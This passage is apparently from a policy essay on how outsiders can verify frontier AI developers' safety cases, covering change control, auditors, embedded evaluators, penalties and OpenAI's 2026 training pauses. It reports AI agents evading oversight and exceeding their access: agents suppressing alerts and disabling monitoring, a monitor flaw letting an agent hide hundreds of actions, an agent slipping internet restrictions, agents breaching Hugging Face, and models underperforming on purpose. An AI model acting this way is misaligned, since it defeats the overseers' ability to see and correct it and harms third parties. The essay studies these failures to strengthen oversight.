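The NRC says its present rule can discourage operators from using more accurate tools, and the same could happen with AI tests. Its proposed rule would let an operator adopt a new method without prior approval if the NRC had approved the operator's programme for checking that such methods are trustworthy. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC independently, doubts that this would be easy for new reactor designs. Its letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), explains that these designs lack operating experience to check a method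 against, and frontier models have even less.

Over a few months, the developer makes ten small changes to the monitor and its settings. Each raises the miss rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 4% to 9%.

Engineers who compare each version only with the one before it see a half-point rise every time and may call it minimal, even at the third change, when the rate reaches 5.5% and the limit requires them to stop. The developer should therefore measure every change from the last approved version.

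This is harder because small increases are difficult to measure. In a test of 200 attacks, a half-point increase is one extra miss, which could easily be luck. To detect a rise from 4% to 4.5% reliably, the developer would need to run about 25,000 attacks on each version. It can't do that for every small change, but it can test the accumulated changes together, since a rise from 4% to 9% is far easier to detect.

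Small losses can also build up across safeguards. Suppose the monitor's miss rate doubles from 2% to 4% and the sandbox's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Each rate may still be within its own limit, but if the failures are independent, the chance that both safeguards fail in the same attack rises fourfold, from two in 10,000 to eight in 10,000.

The NRC's proposal would limit the running total of risk as well as the risk added by each change. An operator could use risk calculations to show that a change is minimal if it adds less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The total yearly chance would have to stay below 1 in 10,000, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The proposal has matching limits for large early releases of radiation.

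The cap is useful but loose, because a plant that starts at half the maximum could make about 100 changes of nearly the largest permitted size before reaching it. An AI developer should set a tighter cap, for example by requiring consent once changes have together raised the miss rate by one point since the last approval.

The proposal wasn't law in July, when the chairman told Power Magazine that he hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027 (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

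### Who sorts the changes

The developer has to do the first screening, because only its staff see every change. People disagree about who should write the screening criteria and who should be able to overrule the result.

| View | Who writes the criteria | Who can stop a change beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Developers own their safety cases | The developer | Its own managers |
| Law holds developers to what they publish | Mostly the developer, in its published framework | Its own managers. The state can act afterwards |
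| A regulator approves first | The regulator | The regulator, for material changes |
| Binding safety cases reward paperwork | The people who run the system, with critics from outside the team | Whoever is responsible for the activity |

Developers can classify their own changes as material or minor within minutes, but a manager who is behind schedule on a training run has a strong incentive to call a change minor. Publishing the criteria helps a little, because outsiders can see if a developer defines "material" so narrowly that nothing qualifies, but they still can't see how it classified a particular change.

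A developer can use both an eight-question form and an open discussion of how a change could go wrong. Sceptics would probably prefer the discussion, since San Onofre had a detailed regulation and the engineers' doubts still didn't stop the project, but the form at least records who answered "no".

A regulator can check a developer's screening by auditing a sample of the changes that the developer approved alone. If five of 200 such changes should have gone to the regulator and an auditor checks 40 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about two in three. The auditor would do better by choosing changes to important safeguards and those that drew objections. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly recommended early audits because the proposed rule would leave operators to judge, with little guidance, whether a change preserves safety margins and backup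 protections.

The best arrangement for AI would combine several of these methods. Engineers would make routine changes under a plan agreed in advance, while new tools, new limits and new test methods would need consent. Outside auditors would have to check that the developer was honest about which changes were routine.

### Emergency changes

Waiting for review can be more dangerous than making the change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of leaving the system alone, since leaving it alone may be riskier if someone has found a critical flaw. American nuclear operators may depart from their licence conditions in an emergency if they need to act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate action within the rules. They must notify the NRC promptly.

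Suppose staff at the imaginary developer discover at two in the morning that a fault in the sandbox lets the model reach the internet. They should cut the connection at once and tell the approver later. The developer could allow this under a few conditions:

- The change only restricts the system, for example by pausing a run, removing a tool or adding a second monitor beside the first.
- Staff can reverse it.
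- They record the time, the reason and the exact change when they make it.
- They tell the approver within 24 hours.
- The approver reviews the change within seven days.

The restriction to simple, protective measures matters because a hurried repair can do harm. Retraining the model to stop a bad behaviour should need review first, since the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead. Switching off a monitor that wakes staff with false alarms should also need review, however urgent it feels.

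A permanent repair to the sandbox would go through the ordinary procedure. If the approver rejects the repair, the run should stay paused until the developer has a better one, because going back to the old sandbox would bring back the fault.

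## Whether outsiders can verify the claims

An approver who reviews an emergency repair to the sandbox has to work from the developer's own log, test results and explanation. If one of these is wrong, the approver probably won't notice. External verification means people who don't work for the developer check its claims and can see the evidence behind them.

Outsiders can ask whether the developer did what it said, whether its evidence is accurate, and whether its argument shows that the system is safe enough. Each question needs its own answer, because a developer can follow every procedure in a bad safety case, or base a good argument on miscounted test results.

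### What each check needs

The imaginary developer promised that a run would pause if nobody answered an urgent alert within 30 minutes. To check this, an auditor needs the alert logs and someone to explain them. Suppose the auditor draws 60 alerts at random and finds that staff answered in time or the run paused in every case. If the rule had failed for 5% of all alerts, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. This check takes ordinary audit skills and little knowledge of AI, but it depends on complete logs, and tamper-evident records don't help if the developer never logged an alert.

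The developer also reported that testers got past the monitor in four of 200 attempts. To check that figure, the auditor needs the model, the monitor and the test transcripts. Repeating the test would be of limited use. If the auditor's team succeeded nine times, that would not show the developer was dishonest, because two tests of the same system would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The auditor would learn more by checking the developer's count against the original transcripts and confirming that the monitor the developer tested is the one in use.

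To judge the whole argument, an outsider needs the unredacted safety case and the freedom to look for hazards it leaves out. This is the hardest check because even full access isn't enough. An auditor would still have to decide what to infer from a 2% miss rate in staged attacks, since the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Judging a safety case takes much the same knowledge as writing a correct one, and AISI's staff thought nobody yet had that knowledge.

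### The case for private verifiers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more documents can't produce well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them. Other industries let independent experts read the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

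They want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise and staff or work quickly enough. They also expect a commercial benefit, since a hospital or an insurer could use AI with more confidence if an independent auditor had checked the developer's claims.

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets independent evaluators see that information and publish their reasoning about the risks.

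Private verification is compatible with any view about who should control a safety case. A developer can commission it, a law can require it, and a regulator can use the results. Sceptics also have a reason to want it, because they think the people who write safety cases neglect to look for faults, and an outsider can do that.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor can be right about one system and still misjudge the developer, which they call an abstraction error. The audited model may be the best-behaved of dozens, while an internal one has wider permissions. The developer may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and the developer may protect its public product well but its model weights poorly. A safety case covers one system or activity, so an auditor who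 checks only the safety case could make any of these errors.

### Four levels of assurance

Their main proposal is a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Achievable |
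| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, unredacted safety cases, and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model, with authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to understand the company's systems, hardware and management, and to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

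At AAL-1, an auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and relies heavily on the company's written statements. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for models that deliberately underperform, and compares statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and that the leading companies move to AAL-2 soon.

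Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception by the company. The scale is useful because auditors who use it must state these limits in advance. However, it measures the auditor's confidence, not the developer's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are very weak. A company that advertised its "AAL-2 audit" as a mark of quality would mislead people who didn't know what the level measures.

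Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case has a similar expiry condition.

### Checking whether a company follows its framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an outsider assess whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to deal with the risks. By the time the paper was written, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

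Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their safety frameworks more closely and to reassure staff and outsiders. The reviews cost money and risk leaks and damage to the company's reputation. Developers would also have to decide who conducts the review, which sources the reviewer may use, how to assess compliance, what to publish, what happens after a bad result and how often to repeat the review. Homewood and colleagues offer modest and ambitious options for each decision, so a company can start small.

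Having outsiders check whether a developer followed its own framework is probably the best place to start, because people can only hold a developer to its commitments if they can find out whether it kept them. This also relies less on scarce expertise than judging whether a model is safe. But a developer with an undemanding framework will pass easily, and a vague framework leaves the reviewer little to check. Where OpenAI's framework relies on "holistic judgment", a reviewer could confirm that the right people met and made a judgment, but could hardly show that they had broken the rule.

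### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done most of the outside reviewing so far. It used to be careful not to overstate its work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and explained that METR had no formal arrangements for access.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR also drew on its own earlier measurements of Claude models. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and said it had received more access than in any of its previous evaluations.

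In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR reviewed both versions and added an appendix on the differences. This is useful because readers can tell which text METR examined. METR (2026) did the same in May for the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research, and promised a further review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion.

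METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that Anthropic's argument depended substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, a survey of how staff used its models and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished evidence out of the report.

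The reviews mainly examine whether Anthropic's argument follows from evidence the company chose to provide. This is useful because a second expert reader often finds gaps. But METR would have struggled to discover that an internal test was wrong or that a team had ignored a procedure, unless someone mentioned it in an interview.

### Testing the safeguards directly

METR has also checked evidence more directly, by attacking the monitoring systems that developers rely on. According to METR's list of updates, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

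METR and Redwood Research each sent a person to OpenAI for a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two evaluators could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it issued them stayed in the building. Among other flaws, the evaluators found one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from OpenAI's monitoring system.

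OpenAI later told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. This omission is important for a safety case because the test showed that an earlier claim about the monitor was too optimistic, and the only evidence for the improved claim comes from the developer. The evaluators could have checked that claim in a short return visit.

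### The Hugging Face investigation

In August, two METR staff and a Redwood researcher investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

They had far too much to read in that time, since the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. So they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the AI analysis often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He added that nobody had good methods for understanding what many agents were doing together.

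Mother Jones used these admissions to question how complete the investigation was. That criticism is fair, but readers know about the weaknesses because the investigators published them. The investigation also suggests that access and time are separate problems. More days on site would have let people check more of the AI's work, but even with permanent access, six people would still have needed software to sort 70,000 items, and anyone verifying their account would have had to verify that software too.

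### Embedded evaluators

In September, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". The first arrangements differ a good deal.

| Arrangement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Broad risk assessment by six staff | Office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to Anthropic's risk teams. No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto by Anthropic. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
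| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed limits |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and data, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
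| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, many transcripts, selected tests and safety-case documentation | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has started in that tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

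METR's position at Anthropic is the best one yet for answering all three questions. Its staff have access like a risk team's, so they can compare the claims in a report with what people at the company did. But they are not allowed to see model architecture, which could matter because a design change may make a model harder to monitor.

OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The two intend to follow up in early 2027 with a longer assessment that includes how test results affect release decisions.

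Critics have also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale called this a glaring omission. Her point is strongest for compliance, because if engineers switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, they are more likely to have mentioned it in a chat than in a form. thezvi notes that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Outsiders could answer that question more easily than the ones OpenAI has given them.

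OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. But asking OpenAI for confirmation may reveal what an employee told Apollo. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but the researchers' former colleagues might reasonably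 hesitate before talking to Apollo.

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That could make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to verification.

### Laws, the White House Accord and a standards body

These arrangements are all voluntary, and the developers could end them. Illinois, however, has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits starting in 2028.

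California's legislators have considered two bills that would support private auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take complaints about their misconduct, but it wouldn't itself require any developer to commission an audit.

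Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is not legally enforceable, and its main effect so far may be that companies cite it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which doesn't require the employee-like access that Altman had promised.

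Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis's proposed testing body follows a similar pattern. At the start of December, the authority was still a plan.

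FINRA is a good model only if developers copy the parts they would find inconvenient. Its members fund it, but a broker generally can't deal with the public without joining, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. A standards body that companies could leave at will, with no agency above it, would be a trade association that also carries out inspections. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that choices like these would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator could work.

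The mandatory tests in Hassabis's plan would address part of this concern. The founders' influence is harder to deal with. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has used the word "cartel". Smaller developers could have seats on the board, and a public agency could approve the standards, so that the three founders would not be writing rules for their competitors on their own.

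### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators not to depend on it financially, which seems hard to reconcile with Accenture's position.

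METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work. METR can afford to refuse it because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges free access and computing credits from developers, and a non-profit still needs an invitation. METR's pilot with four companies shows how this can affect a report. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though readers would have found them useful.

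Financial auditing has rules that partly address the conflict of interest created when a company pays its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, required a committee of the board rather than management to hire them, and created a body to inspect them, but companies still pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with standard contracts and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Legislators could go further by charging developers a fee and having the inspecting body assign the auditors.

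Formal independence would not be enough. QinetiQ was formally independent when it signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. Somebody also has to check a sample of the auditors' work.

### Confidential information

Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another developer while embedded at one. The evaluators' own security is also a fair concern. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

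The usual way to give outside evaluators access to confidential information is to have them work on the developer's premises and devices, under a strict agreement, and take away only their conclusions. Access to the most sensitive files could be limited to one or two members of the team. These measures don't resolve the disagreement over what to publish, because the same fact about a model's design may be both a trade secret and the reason the model is dangerous.

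Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a biosecurity test that used secure computation, in which software runs the test without either side seeing the other's confidential data. The computation took just over a minute. Google DeepMind researchers wrote of such a test that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The method suits a fixed set of questions, but an investigator who needs to read emails and ask follow-up questions can't use it.

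### Too few people

METR has six people at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that six people reading a developer's internal documents would spend most of their time keeping up.

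Six people can't review everything, but auditors in other fields don't try to. They take samples, concentrate on the most important claims and state what they left out. A safety case makes this easier because it shows which claims the others depend on. Brundage and colleagues also propose that a lead auditor bring in specialist subcontractors, and ordinary auditors with some training could do compliance reviews.

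Banning evaluators from working for two developers at once would make the shortage worse. It would also stop them from learning what other developers normally do, and that knowledge is one of an outsider's main advantages. A cooling-off period before evaluators join a competitor would protect trade secrets with fewer drawbacks.

### Reviews that arrive late

METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. By the second date, Claude Opus 5.5 had been available for six weeks. A review can therefore appear shortly before Anthropic replaces the reviewed report with its next one.

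Evaluators can work faster when the question is narrow. METR published a summary of its tests on Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched it. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work by how quickly things change. Auditors would examine management and safety culture in occasional long reviews, look again after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for filters and settings that change every day. Embedded evaluators can also start before the developer has finished its safety case. But if the developer may release the model without waiting for them, a finding that arrives after release can only lead to a correction. A rule requiring the developer to wait for their report would fix this, but it would cause the delays that Dean Ball objects to.

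### Publishing bad news

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had the right to publish without Anthropic's approval.

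Developers have a legitimate reason to delay publishing some findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers routinely allow this because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but they normally set a deadline so that the company can't postpone publication by not fixing the flaw. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include disclosure periods.

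Redactions are harder for outsiders to judge. After testing OpenAI's monitor, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary. Under their agreement, OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two groups couldn't disclose the redactions independently. The agreement didn't stop them from publishing the finding that an agent could have evaded the monitor. Anthropic's terms are better because METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, even if it can't reveal the redacted text.

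Transluce can likewise report whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, but under the terms of the pilot it can't publish results about models used only inside the company. The public knows least about these models, and laws like SB 53 don't require transparency reports on them. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests missed serious deception in an internal model, it will give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then press OpenAI's management to act.

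## What happens when a developer breaks its safety case

An evaluator who finds that a developer has switched off a monitor it promised to run can report it, but someone else has to make the developer switch it back on or pay for what happened while it was off. The monitor may be off for months before a model does any damage, so the developer can be penalized before any harm occurs.

| Consequence | What triggers it | When it acts | Available against AI developers in December 2026? |
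|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic internal stop | An alert that nobody clears in time | Before harm, if the monitor works | Yes, where the developer has built one |
| Regulator's stop order | Officials decide that a model is too dangerous or breaks the rules | Before or after harm | In the EU. American officials have improvised with export controls |
| Loss of permission | A condition of the regulator's consent no longer holds | Usually before harm | No |
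| Fine | The state proves a violation | After the breach, sometimes before harm | In California and the EU, and in New York from January |
| Civil liability | Someone suffers harm and shows that the developer is responsible | After harm | Yes, under general law |
| Contract or insurance terms | The developer breaks a promise to a customer, an insurer or the state | Either, depending on the terms | Where someone has negotiated them |
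| Exposure by staff | An employee tells officials or the public | Either | Yes, with some legal protection |

Civil liability works best when the developer can pay for the damage. thezvi argues that some expected damage from training could be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but that this doesn't extend to unbounded damage. A safety case would help an injured company in court because it records which precautions the developer thought necessary.

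An insurer could act earlier by testing the monitor before selling cover, and could refuse a claim if the developer had switched it off. But insurers price risks from past losses, and there are few from frontier models. A state can also negotiate terms. When California cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico.

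Employees are often the first to know about a breach. Under SB 53, they can sue a developer that retaliates against them for disclosing catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Nobody can bring a private suit over the breach itself.

### What a breach would cost

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is about $184 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in California's maximum fine of $1 million in about eight minutes, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in about 23 minutes. This and the other revenue figures here are best treated as unaudited, but the comparison doesn't depend on exact figures.

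The maximum EU fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. A fine in 2026 could therefore have reached about $138 million, which is equal to about 18 hours of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

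A developer also has to consider the chance of being caught. If it could save $10 million by switching off a monitor for a month, it would compare that saving with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Chance of a fine | Expected cost, one violation in California | Expected cost, EU maximum on 2025 revenue | Fine needed to cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
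| 100% | $1 million | $138 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $69 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $28 million | $50 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $7 million | $200 million |

A single Californian fine wouldn't deter this developer even if the state were certain to catch it. The maximum EU fine would deter it if the Commission imposed the full amount and the chance of a fine was above about 7%. Raising the chance of a fine from 5% to 20% increases the expected fine as much as quadrupling the penalty would, and it also means officials find more of the broken safeguards.

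These sums don't include the other costs of getting caught. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October 2026, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). If investors learned that a developer had lied about a safeguard, it could easily lose more than $1 million.

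A stop order would cost far more than an American fine. If one model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, each day without it would cost about $92 million. Shutdowns also cost nuclear operators far more than fines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined Northeast Utilities $2.1 million in 1997 over Millstone, where Unit 3 was out of service for more than two years. An operator that might lose permission to run has a good reason to keep its safety case accurate, even when the fines are small.

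### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence so far on internal stops comes from OpenAI, which stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. The August measures below come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

| What stopped | Trigger | What OpenAI required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools on research clusters | The Hugging Face breach in July | A more secure way to run code, and an assessment of each workload |
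| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The breach, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Smaller runs, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Training and tool use by the most capable models, in September | An agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot | Additional safeguards that OpenAI was confident in |

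The pauses were expensive, and OpenAI could have done less if it had only wanted good publicity. It said the new security work had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity.

In August OpenAI also acted partly because of a threshold it had written down in advance. Astra had not yet attacked anyone when early results suggested that it might be "Critical", so a framework can lead a company to stop before harm occurs. But the other main trigger was the breach, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

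OpenAI has since tried to shorten that delay. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps worked, a run would stop within about an hour, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days. However, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

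OpenAI itself decided on each pause and judged whether it had met the conditions for resuming, and no regulator had to agree. It restarted the large run on 28 August. The public learned what had stopped from OpenAI's own statements. An embedded evaluator with access to computing records could confirm when a run stopped and restarted, and whether the promised safeguards were in place by the restart. This would require little of OpenAI and would provide much stronger evidence that it carried out its next pause as promised.

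### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as "High" in cyber ability. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, claimed that the release breached OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the claim that the "High" classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

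OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the misalignment safeguards were meant to apply only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

The Midas Project's claim is an allegation, and OpenAI may sincerely have intended the narrower rule. But OpenAI's reading makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which it can't reliably measure, so a model could need them without anyone being able to show it. Under Buhl and colleagues' principle that a reader should presume a system unsafe, OpenAI would have had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy before leaving the safeguards out.

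OpenAI could also have amended the framework before the release and explained the change. Instead, it settled the question in a model's safety report, which narrowed the commitment in practice without revising the text. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released. A developer could appoint someone in advance to do this, much as companies name an arbitrator in a contract.

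An exact limit makes it easy to see when a model exceeds it, but a developer can still dispute whether the limit applies to that model. In August 2025, Gallagher reports, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A safety case therefore needs to state which models each limit covers, as well as the figure.

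### Investigations and lawsuits

Most official actions in 2026 responded to models breaking into other people's systems. These actions are requests, investigations and allegations, and none is based on a court's finding that a developer broke its safety case.

The FTC is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies broke the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It began the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information, which an agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. At the start of that month, *FTC Opens Probe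 of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violation.

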